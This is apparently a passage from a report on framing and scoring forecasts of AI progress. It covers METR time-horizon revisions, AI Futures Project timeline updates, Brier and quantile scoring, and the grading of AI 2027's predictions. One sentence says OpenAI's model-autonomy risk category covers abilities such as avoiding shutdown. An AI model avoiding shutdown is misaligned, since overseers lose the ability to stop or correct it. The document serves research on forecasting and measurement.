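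The audit also affects how to read forecasts that have already resolved. Before it came out, Epoch AI doubted that flawed problems were holding scores near 80%, because other analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI's higher figure makes it more plausible that flawed problems were the cause, but this is still uncertain because models had together solved 87% of the problems across all of Epoch AI's runs.

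This clause would have helped a question that was still open in February: *"If the developer of a leading model stops reporting this score, the resolver will use Epoch AI's result as it stands on the closing date. Scores on other tests do not count."* The last sentence matters because OpenAI now recommends a different test, SWE-bench Pro, which a resolver might otherwise substitute. The clause only allows the question to resolve. If the team still wants to know how well AI can program, it should open a new question on a better test and keep the old one open.

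METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do on their own, changed its main measure, the time horizon, twice in the first three months of 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the January change, which introduced a larger set of tasks and new testing software. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error.

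In March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. Suppose forecasters had to predict whether any model would reach ten hours. The correction could have lowered a model's measured horizon from 11 hours to below nine, changing the answer from yes to no.

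The protecting clause here has to treat corrections and new versions differently: *"The resolver will use METR's Time Horizon 1.1 values as they stand on the closing date, including corrections. If METR introduces a new version, the last values under 1.1 count."* A correction makes the same measurement more accurate, while a new version with different tasks changes what is measured. The clause is practical because METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, offers the old version alongside the new one, with code and raw data. However, METR may test the newest models only under a later version. For a question that runs for several years, it may be better to accept the new version and let forecasters set their ranges to allow for the change.

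METR may also run out of tasks that are hard enough. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost far more to build and to test on people. A question with a high threshold therefore needs one more sentence: *"If METR publishes only a lower bound, the answer is yes for any threshold at or below it, and the question is void for any threshold above it."*

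With these precautions, the claim about agents looks like this:

> What will Claude Code's annualised revenue be at the end of 2026? Annualised revenue is one month's revenue times twelve. The answer is the latest figure for November or December 2026 that Anthropic publishes by 23:59 UTC on 31 January 2027. "Over $X" counts as $X. If Anthropic publishes no such figure, the resolver will use the latest one from Reuters for the same months. If Reuters has none, or if Anthropic has merged Claude Code into another product, the question is void. The current value, as of early February 2026, is over $2.5 billion.

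This is about ten times as long as the original claim, and most readers will never need the second half. The resolver will.

### Giving the forecast and recording it

In an invented example, a forecaster asked about revenue could give a median of $8 billion and an 80% range of $4 billion to $20 billion, leaving a 10% chance on each side of the range. She could instead give a 60% chance that revenue will reach $7 billion. The range is usually more useful for forecasting a number, because a single threshold shows little about how likely she considers results far from it.

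A median alone can hide how uncertain a forecaster is. In December 2025, Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. Readers given only the 2032 median would not know that he took both 2027 and the second half of the century seriously.

The team should also label each date clearly, for example as a mode (the single most likely year) or a median. Several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, compared the AI Futures Project's old mode with a date from its new model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead complained about this in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), but accepted that they had not displayed their old medians or new mode very prominently. Kokotajlo's old median was a year later than his mode, so the comparison added about a year to the apparent change.

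Reporters also mistook the default date on the model's website for Kokotajlo's view, although it was based on Lifland's assumptions. A label should therefore include the forecaster's name, the milestone, and whether the date is a model's output or the forecaster's own judgement. In December, the median from Lifland's model was late 2030, but his own median was mid-2032 because he allowed for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

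A sentence written at the time is enough to record a forecast's date and the reasons for it, which are hard to recover later. The same January post reconstructs both men's forecasts for artificial general intelligence since 2018. Where only the year of a forecast survived, Lifland assumed a date in the middle of that year. Kokotajlo's 2018 median of 2070 is a guess based on a 30% chance by 2040 that he had entered on Metaculus. Lifland's own median moved from 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024 and 2035 in mid-2024, and he no longer remembers exactly why.

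Old versions should stay public even when they contain mistakes. After publishing its December model, the AI Futures Project added a dated note saying that it had fixed an error in a chart, which moved the new model's dates "back slightly". The note would have been more helpful if it had given the old and new dates.

Publishing a revised forecast as a new post is often cleaner than editing the old one. On 14 January 2026, a forecaster who now works at METR predicted a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. A month later, the forecaster wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that their forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. Readers can check both views because the second post did not replace the first.

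### Publishing a changed forecast

When a forecast changes, readers need the old value, the new value, the reason, and whether the definition changed. The AI Futures Project reported such a change unusually well in December 2025. With Lifland's assumptions, its new model moved the date for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder, from January 2027 to December 2031. The team divided the five-year shift by cause. About two years came from expecting less help from AI before the milestone, one from slower growth in computing power and staff, one from counting the computing power that experiments need, and one from various updated estimates. Only 0.6 of a year came from AI progress on METR's measure falling behind the team's expectations.

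The two dates differed mostly because the team had changed its mind about how to model progress, and partly because a bug had affected the old date. A reader who saw only the dates might have concluded that AI had slowed down sharply.

The next update, published on 2 April 2026, moved the other way. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. (The December post had put Lifland's median at mid-2032. The difference may be only rounding or a small correction, but a team can avoid such doubts by copying the old value from a dated version.) The main changes behind Kokotajlo's new date were of several kinds:

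| Item | December 2025 | April 2026 | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "automated coder" | AI alone does as well as human coders alone | A company would give up its engineers before its AI | New wording, much the same meaning |
| Models in the data | Up to late 2025 | Adds Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | New evidence |
| METR's measure | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | New measuring tool |
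| Doubling time of the horizon | 5.5 months | 4 months | New estimate, using the new data and the new tool |
| 80% time horizon required | 3 years | 1 year | New assumption |

In the last change, Kokotajlo kept the milestone's definition but decided that AI could reach it with a shorter time horizon, measured at an 80% success rate. He did so because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That is some evidence, but other people can't check a personal impression as they could check a test score.

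The AI Futures Project did not say how much each change contributed, but a rough upper limit can be put on the effect of the lower requirement. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at Kokotajlo's new doubling time, and less if doublings become faster, as he assumes in his model. The whole shift was about a year and a half, so the lower requirement probably explains less than half of it. The rest comes from both faster progress and METR's new version, which shows a faster trend than the old one.

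In the comments on the AI Futures Project's post, Lifland explained why he and Kokotajlo disagree by changing two of Kokotajlo's assumptions in turn. Lengthening the doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months moved the date from June to October 2028. Then raising the required horizon from 1 year to Lifland's own figure of 125 years moved it to December 2029, so the second assumption accounts for most of the gap between them. Kokotajlo could have separated the causes of his own change in the same way, by starting with the old version, altering one thing at a time, and publishing each resulting date.

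It also helps if forecasters say in advance what would change their minds. In December Kokotajlo wrote that he would expect an earlier date if time horizons kept growing at the current pace, or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and a later one if revenue only doubled. The April update cited rapid growth in both horizons and revenue, so those reasons don't seem to have been invented afterwards. The lower horizon requirement was not on his list, though he had warned the list was far from complete.

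In August 2026 the AI Futures Project redefined its forecast dates. They are now forecasts of when each milestone will arrive if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. Earlier documents had implied that the forecasters allowed for such delays, but some forecasters had left them out. The team described its new dates as slightly earlier than before. Leaving out possible delays can only make a date earlier, so the new definition may account for some of that shift. Publishing the August forecast under both definitions would have shown how much.

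The team also reduced its reliance on METR's time horizon. It added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI. For the simplest version of the uplift method, Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2x, that the part above 1x doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to 20x. The part above 1x therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which would put the automated coder's arrival in spring 2028.

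Uplift has a clearer link to the milestone than the time horizon does, but its current value is much less certain. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in an internal survey, while a METR study found at most 1.2x, which METR thought was too low. The same calculation gives about 13 months with a starting value of 4x and about 33 months with 1.2x.

The team found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. However, the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged they might have leaned towards their existing views without realising it. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift estimates. A team that wants such agreement to count as evidence should publish its inputs before it runs the model.

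## Scoring forecasts against outcomes

After a question resolves, a team can score each forecast against the outcome. A suitable scoring rule gives people better scores the more probability they put on what happened, and gives them no reason to exaggerate or hedge.

According to Epoch AI, the median forecaster in AI Digest's 2025 survey gave a 60% chance of a higher OpenAI risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and 65% for model autonomy, which covers abilities such as avoiding shutdown. All three questions resolved yes.

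### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Let p be the probability a forecaster gives to "yes", and let o be 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it is no. Her Brier score on the question is

> (p − o)²

and her overall score is the average across questions. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome:

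> −ln(p) if the answer is yes, −ln(1 − p) if it is no

Lower is again better, and always saying 50% scores 0.693. The three median forecasts come out as follows:

| Risk area | Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | 0.1600 | 0.511 |
| CBRN | 30% | 0.4900 | 1.204 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | 0.1225 | 0.431 |
| Average | | 0.2575 | 0.715 |
| Always saying 50% | 50% | 0.2500 | 0.693 |

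On both scores, the median forecaster did slightly worse than someone who answered 50% to every question. But the CBRN question accounts for almost two-thirds of the Brier total. If the median forecast on that question had been 32% instead of 30%, the average Brier score would have been just under 0.25, slightly better than answering 50% every time.

Three questions would be too few to prove much even without such a close call. If the three probabilities were exactly right and the questions were independent, the forecaster's expected score would be about 0.226, which is 0.024 better than always saying 50%. Luck would typically move her average by about 0.08 in either direction, more than three times that difference.

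The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for confident forecasts. If a forecaster gives 1% to something that then happens, her Brier score is 0.98. At 0.1% it is 0.998, which is hardly any worse. Her logarithmic score rises from 4.6 to 6.9, and at 0% it is infinite. The logarithmic score therefore suits questions about rare disasters, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters a lot. But one typing error can ruin a long record, so teams that use it often set a minimum and maximum probability. They should publish those limits with the scores.

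The scores can also disagree when a question has more than two possible answers. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives the example of a football match that Brazil wins. One forecaster gave 55% to a win, 45% to a draw and 0% to a loss. Another gave 50%, 30% and 20%. The second gets the better Brier score despite giving the actual result a lower probability, because the first put so much on a draw. The first gets the better logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual result.

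Readers should also check which version of the Brier score a team uses. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) reports a version that adds up the squared errors for every answer and runs from 0 to 2. Always forecasting 50% on yes/no questions scores 0.5 on that scale, so a score of 0.3 is respectable there but would be poor on the scale used in this report.

### Why honest probabilities score best

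Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting what she believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2004) note in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that such rules encourage forecasters to be careful as well as honest.

The proof for the Brier score takes one line. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q. She thinks she will score (1 − q)² with probability p, and q² with probability 1 − p. Her expected score is therefore

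> p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

She cannot change the second term, which reflects how uncertain the event is. The first term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so she gets the best (lowest) expected score by reporting her real belief. If she believes the event is 70% likely, her expected score is 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.25 if she reports 90%.

Many reasonable-looking scores fail this test. If a team leaves out the squaring and scores people on the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the forecaster who believes 70% expects to score 0.42 if she reports 70% and a better 0.30 if she reports 100%. Anyone who understood the rule would answer only 0% or 100%.

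The Forecasting Research Institute ran into a mild form of this problem in 2026. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, introduced the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Perfect foresight scores 100% and constant 50% forecasts score 50%, which most people find easier to read than a squared error. The three median forecasts would score 49.3%, which does not mean that 49.3% of them were right. The post first claimed that the index was strictly proper. Kučinskas and colleagues withdrew the claim in March, after two readers pointed out that with a single question the index amounts to the plain distance between forecast and outcome. They found that with as few as ten independent questions, the forecast with the best expected score is already very close to the forecaster's honest one, so the practical harm is small.

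Prizes can also weaken the incentive for honest forecasts that a proper score creates. If only the winner gets anything, a forecaster in third place near the end has a better chance of winning if she enters extreme probabilities than if she reports what she thinks. MacKay was leading his department's 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament with a few games to go, and he protected his lead by entering more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. He recommends collecting all forecasts in advance and making any reward proportional to the score.

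Even when forecasts are collected early, people can gamble on one factor that affects many questions. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine someone forecasting American politics two years ahead, when the presidential election is evenly balanced. She can pick a winner and answer every other question as though that candidate had won. She has a 50% chance of doing terribly, but if her candidate wins, she is much more likely to rank first than someone who forecasts honestly. A forecaster in an AI tournament could do the same by answering every question as though progress will be very fast.

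### Scoring numerical ranges

A question such as "What will Claude Code's annualised revenue be?" needs a different score. Take the invented forecaster who gave a median of $8 billion and an 80% range of $4 billion to $20 billion. She has stated three quantiles: values that she thinks have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being above the outcome. Quantile loss scores each one. For a quantile with value q and level t (0.1, 0.5 or 0.9), and an outcome y, the loss is

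> t × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − t) × (q − y) if y is below q

If revenue turns out to be $15 billion, her losses are 0.1 × 11 for the bottom of the range, 0.5 × 7 for the median and 0.1 × 5 for the top, which add up to 5.1. Compare her with a rival who has the same median but a narrow range of $7 billion to $10 billion:

| Outcome | Total loss, range $4–20 billion | Total loss, range $7–10 billion |
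|---|---|---|
| $9 billion | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| $15 billion | 5.1 | 8.8 |

The narrow range scores better if the outcome falls inside it and much worse if it doesn't. The forecaster again expects her best score when she reports what she believes. Raising her 90% quantile by a dollar adds 10 cents to her penalty if the outcome is below it and removes 90 cents if the outcome is above. The two effects balance only when she thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of being below the quantile.

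If a forecaster gives a full probability distribution, the team can use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) lists it among the strictly proper rules. The formula is

> CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

where F(x) is the probability she gave to an outcome of x or less, and 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 when x is at or above the real outcome y and 0 otherwise. In effect the team asks a yes/no question at every possible threshold ("Will revenue be $5 billion or less? $6 billion or less?") and adds up the Brier scores. For a forecaster who gives one number and no range, CRPS is simply the size of her error.

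Quantile loss and CRPS are measured in the units of the question. A team must therefore rescale an error in billions of dollars and one in percentage points before averaging them, and the scale it chooses determines which questions count most in the average. It should report numerical and yes/no results separately. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests language models on forecasts about a simulated world, found that some models ranked well on the Brier score but lower on a rescaled CRPS.

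### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is better than another's by 0.02 on average. The gap between their scores will vary from question to question, and on any single question it can be large and favor either forecaster.

 Assume that this gap has a standard deviation of 0.15 per question. Over N independent questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.15/√N. For 0.02 to equal two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out luck, the team needs

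> N = (2 × 0.15 / 0.02)² = 225 questions

With 225 questions, the measured gap will fall short of the threshold about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. The team needs about 440 questions to detect the difference four times in five.

Other estimates are lower because they assume less noise. MacKay shows that the standard deviation of the average gap over N questions is less than d/√N, where d is the typical difference between the two people's probabilities. If they usually differ by about 10 percentage points, 100 questions are enough to distinguish a gap of 0.02 from noise. When MacKay himself won in 2010, his margin was 0.002 over 64 matches, and he concluded that he had probably been lucky.

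A simulation in *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* compared a perfect forecaster, who knew every true probability, with rivals whose forecasts had random errors. Over 50 questions, a rival whose forecasts were off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat the perfect forecaster about 24% of the time. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard statistical test detected the difference less than half the time.

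All these figures are calculated as if the questions were independent, but AI questions rarely are. One strong new model can raise scores in mathematics, programming and computer use within a week. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks tend to rise together. The three risk ratings are also related, because OpenAI decided all of them and some abilities count towards more than one.

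If every pair of questions has the same correlation r in the score gap, N questions carry about as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. With 225 questions and a correlation of only 0.05, that is about 18 independent questions. Adding more questions barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, which is 20 here. Real questions come in clusters, so the loss of information is usually smaller. Still, a team that forecast fast progress in one year and was right on thirty questions may have made only one correct judgment, that progress would be fast. Results from several years are much better evidence.

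Teams can group related questions before estimating the margin of error. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) sorted its questions into nine families and drew 2,000 random samples of whole families, recalculating the gap between forecasters each time. The spread of the results shows how much the gap depends on a few families. An AI team could group its questions by the model release or company announcement most likely to settle them.

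### Choosing a baseline

A scorecard of Brier scores is hard to interpret if it doesn't give the rate at which events happened. If only one event in ten happens, someone who says 10% every time scores 0.09, which is slightly better than a score of 0.10 that might look excellent next to 0.25. MacKay warns against comparing scores across tournaments in which events happened at different rates.

The simplest baseline for AI questions is the status quo, which assumes that nothing changes, but it is weak because the field moves so fast. On the three risk ratings, a forecaster who gave each rise a 10% chance would have scored 0.81. A trend extrapolation is usually harder to beat. On AI Digest's revenue question, the answer was $30.4 billion, and the median forecast of $16 billion easily beat the survey's status quo figure of $4.7 billion. Tripling that figure, at the top of the growth rates many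 respondents mentioned, gives $14.1 billion, so the median forecast was only about $2 billion closer to the answer than this simple extrapolation.

The team has to fix the trend, including its starting value and growth rate, before the outcome is known. Otherwise it can choose a baseline that makes its forecasters look good. Starting from the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI later estimated would also be unfair, because respondents didn't have that figure.

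The crowd median is often the hardest baseline to beat, because combining forecasts cancels many individual mistakes. It must be taken at the same time as the forecast, or a later forecaster gets credit for news the crowd had not yet seen. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) addressed this by comparing each forecast with the median of the previous 11, each from a different person.

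A team can compare a forecaster with a baseline by subtracting the baseline's score from the forecaster's. Some teams instead report a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's. The three risk ratings have a skill score of −0.03 against a baseline of always saying 50%. Subtraction is safer because, as MacKay points out, dividing by the score of a baseline that varies between questions can make a proper score improper.

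### When people answer different questions

Easy questions can make a mediocre forecaster look better than a good one. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) found that, across seven language models, differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores and differences between models accounted for 0.5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench faces this problem constantly, because new models join every few weeks and get new questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe its solution, the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

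> adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of this question + average difficulty

Suppose the average difficulty is 0.20. A forecaster who scores 0.30 on a question with difficulty 0.35 gets an adjusted score of 0.15. Another who scores 0.10 on a question with difficulty 0.05 gets 0.25. The first now ranks higher, because she did better than expected on a hard question.

The scores depend on how the institute estimates each question's difficulty. For questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, it uses the Brier score of the market's forecast. For questions generated from data series, it uses a statistical model that estimates question difficulty and forecaster skill together. This method works well when many forecasters answer the same questions. GPT-4.5 answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, who had given their forecasts in July 2024, so the two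 could be compared only through other AI models.

ForecastBench had superforecasters ahead in October 2025, but in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The p-value for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, was 0.41, so equally good forecasters would often differ by that much through luck. A small sample can produce the same result when there is a real difference. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing improving AI systems with human forecasts that were two years old. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound, and the institute had itself listed the age of the human forecasts as a caveat. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

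*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared ForecastBench's entrants with the market price they had been given. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than that price. None did significantly better after a correction for testing so many entrants, a few of whom would look skilled by luck. Cassi AI's system and the superforecaster median came closest, and each did significantly better than the price when tested on its own. The superforecasters' result rests on only 57 resolved market questions.

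An adjusted score can also change when the forecasts haven't. Dominus found that the superforecasters' published Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026 because the average difficulty in the formula had risen. Adjusted scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same day's table.

### Checking calibration

To draw a calibration plot, a team sorts forecasts into bins, such as 60% to 80%, and plots the average forecast in each bin against the share of those events that happened. Points on the diagonal show good calibration. If events given about a 90% chance happen only 75% of the time, the forecaster is overconfident.

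Calibration alone is not enough. Imagine 100 events, half of which happen. One forecaster says 50% every time, so she is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another says 80% for 50 of the events, of which 35 happen, and 20% for the other 50, of which 15 happen. He is overconfident, because the true frequencies are 70% and 30%, but he scores 0.22. The Brier score splits into three parts that explain the result:

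> Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the share of events that happen, or 0.25 here. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each bin's frequency and f, which is 0.04 for the second forecaster and zero for the first. Statisticians usually call this part "resolution", which is unrelated to resolving a question. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between forecast and frequency in each bin, which is 0.01 for the second forecaster. His ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones more than makes up for his overconfidence.

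His overconfidence still matters to anyone who acts on his numbers, a point *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) makes about decisions that weigh a probability against costs. A government that would act on an 80% risk but not a 70% one would act too often if it relied on his forecasts.

Small teams seldom have enough forecasts for a useful calibration plot. If a perfectly calibrated person makes ten forecasts of 70%, the chance that five to nine of the events happen is over 90%. The bins also mix very different questions. Merkle and Hartman (2018) warn in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that the usual three-part split of the Brier score suits repeated forecasts of the same kind of event, such as rain, but works poorly for varied questions with different time spans and frequent updates.

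For numerical forecasts, the equivalent check is whether about 80% of the 80% ranges contain the outcome. The check needs many questions, not just many forecasters. In the AI Digest survey, 57.7% of the 111 ranges for company revenue contained the outcome, but all 111 depended on that same outcome.

### Scoring over a question's lifetime

Forecasting gets easier as the closing date approaches, so scores should account for when a forecast was made as well as how accurate it was. A common method is to score the forecast that stands on each day and average the daily scores. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* used this method, called the mean daily Brier score. When someone joined late, the organisers filled in the missing days with the median score of the other forecasters.

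Suppose a question is open for 100 days and resolves yes, and the median score before day 91 is 0.09. Three forecasters could look very different under different rules:

| Forecaster | Last forecast only | Average over days taking part | Average over all days, gaps filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% from the first day | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 50% for 90 days, then 95% | 0.003 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Joins on day 91 with 95% | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.081 |

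Only the last column gives the first forecaster proper credit for being right early. A yearly survey with one deadline avoids this problem if everyone forecasts at about the same time.

### How a record can look better than it is

The easiest way to improve a score is to leave out questions. Without the CBRN question, the median forecaster's average on the risk ratings falls from 0.2575 to 0.141. Voiding a question also affects the average. If AI Digest had counted its void persuasion question (median forecast 40%) as "no", the 0.2575 average would have fallen to 0.233. Counting it as "yes" would have raised the average to 0.283.

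Forecasters can also choose which questions to answer. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that skipping some questions can improve the expected average score of even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. If her average Brier score is 0.16, she should expect any question with a probability between 20% and 80% to worsen it. Teams can prevent this selective answering by requiring a forecast for every question or filling in missing forecasts. ForecastBench requires models to answer 95% of questions and enters 50% for the rest.

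Questions with distant deadlines can distort a track record. "Will this happen before 2030?" can resolve yes at any time before the deadline, but it can resolve no only in 2030. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to ten such events and three happen by the end of 2027. Her Brier score on resolved questions is then 0.01, close to a perfect 0. If the other seven never happen, her final score will be 0.57. An interim scorecard should include only questions whose closing date has passed.

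Resolving an ambiguous question leniently can improve a team's score more than real skill does. If a team gave an event 80% and counts an ambiguous outcome as a yes, its Brier score on that question is 0.04 instead of 0.64. Over 20 questions, that one ruling improves the average by 0.03, more than the gap of 0.02 that takes hundreds of questions to detect. When a ruling is doubtful, the team should publish the average under both answers.

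### A checklist for reading a scorecard

1. Find the full list of questions, including void and unanswered ones, and check that the team published it before the outcomes were known.
2. Check which score the team used, its scale, and whether lower or higher is better.
3. Look for the score of a simple trend and of the crowd median on the same questions. A comparison with always saying 50% is not enough.
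4. Count the questions, then count the separate causes behind them. Be very cautious if there are fewer than about 100 questions or if they all come from one year.
5. Ask for the margin of error on the gap between forecasters, and whether it allows for related questions.
6. If the forecasters answered different questions, find out how the team adjusted for difficulty and how many questions they shared.
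7. Check when each person forecast and how the team treated late entries and updates.
8. Exclude questions that resolved early if others with the same deadline are still open.
9. See who resolved the questions, then reverse the two or three most doubtful rulings and recalculate the average.
10. Find out how many people or models entered. The best of 500 needs a much larger lead than the better of two.

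## Grading a team's own published predictions

A scoring rule needs a probability for each question, but the scenario *AI 2027* gives many dates and figures without one. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), its team instead estimated how fast AI was progressing relative to the scenario. The team put measurable progress during 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace and judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

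### The pace-of-progress multiplier

The team measures progress against its scenario with a pace-of-progress multiplier. A value of 1 means that progress matches the scenario's pace, 2 means that it is twice as fast, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. For an event with a date, the multiplier is the time the event took in the scenario divided by the time it took in reality.

In the scenario, the leading AI company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, about six months after publication. Dividing the predicted time by the actual time gives a multiplier of 2/6, or roughly 0.33. Lifland later gave the team's own figure as 44%. Rounded dates could explain the difference. The scenario was published on 3 April, and if the other two dates are known only to the month, the multiplier could be anywhere from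 0.28 (1 June and 31 October) to 0.49 (30 June and 1 October).

Valuation also moves in jumps, because a private company usually gets a new one only when it raises money. By spring 2026 Lifland thought valuations roughly matched the scenario, in which the leading company is worth $1 trillion in April. He relied on secondary markets, where existing shareholders sell to other investors. Based on official funding rounds alone, OpenAI was worth $852 billion.

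Some predictions give a value for a specific date. A simple way to grade these is to divide the actual gain by the predicted gain. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, so the gain was 2.5 points out of a predicted 13, for a grade of 0.19.

This grade depends heavily on the starting value. In a comment on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, an outside assessment, Aaron Staley wished the scenario's authors had stated which score they considered the best at the time of writing. The benchmark's public leaderboard showed 62.4% to 65%, roughly what Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored with a single attempt at each problem. With that range as the starting value, the same result would earn about 0.5.

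The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting $18 billion annualised for the leading company, while OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Lifland's average grade for revenue and valuation was 80%, which implies a revenue grade of about 116% if the two were weighted equally.

### How the average drives the headline

The team graded 15 numerical predictions, which had a mean multiplier of 75% and a median of 84%. For its headline figure, it instead grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories. The result ranged from 58% to 66% depending on the kind of average, so the headline figure of 65% is near the top of the range.

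The results differ mainly because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, the processing power behind AI systems, and compute grew mostly on pace. If those seven had averaged 1, the other eight would have needed to average only 0.53 for an overall mean of 75%. Averaging by category gives compute the weight of one category instead of almost half the total.

The choice matters because the team uses the multiplier to adjust its expectations. The scenario's takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, lasts from about January to December 2027. Stretching the time since April 2025 by each multiplier gives these dates:

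| Average | Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest result | 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| By category, headline | 65% | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| Mean of 15 predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of 15 predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The same 15 grades can therefore move the start of the takeoff by 11 months and the end by 18. At a 65% pace, the team expected the takeoff to run from late 2027 to mid-2029. It then allowed for slower growth in training compute and the number of human researchers, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

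The AI Futures Project gave a sensible reason for averaging by category. Most of its uncertainty concerns how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute, and it can track capabilities directly, so it did not want compute to dominate the result. It also chose the lower, less flattering figure, so deliberate self-promotion is an unlikely motive. But that figure was closer to the later dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected by then. A team can avoid questions about why it chose an averaging method by publishing its categories and weights along with its predictions.

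Weighting categories equally causes a different problem, because a category with one shaky estimate can count as much as a category with seven firm ones. In an invented example with five categories averaging 65%, removing one graded 17% would raise the average of the other four to 77%. The real grading included a 17%, for the speed-up of AI research.

### When the original prediction contained a mistake

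Two of the predictions were hard to grade because the team had made mistakes in 2025. One was about METR's coding time horizon at an 80% success rate. The team had shared a graph of its expected path that contained an error. The real horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the team's original model, taken from the runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

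Only 0.66 belongs in a track record, because it is based on the graph that readers saw in April 2025. They could not have known that a different curve would later count as the prediction. The 1.04 is still useful as evidence about the underlying model, which may be worth keeping even though the team graphed its output incorrectly. The team was right to publish both numbers and explain the error.

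The same difficulty could return when the team grades its predictions for 2026. In its original model, a world on the scenario's schedule reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. In its newer model, a trajectory that the team shaped by hand to match the scenario reaches a horizon of about a year by then. A real horizon of ten weeks would be far ahead of the first figure and far behind the second, so the team should decide which figure to grade against before the results come in.

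The other hard case was AI software R&D uplift, which is how many times faster AI software research goes when researchers have AI to help them. In the scenario, uplift reaches 1.9x by the end of 2026. After the team wrote the scenario, METR published a trial in which experienced open-source programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. The team later lowered its estimate for early-2025 uplift, and its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of that year.

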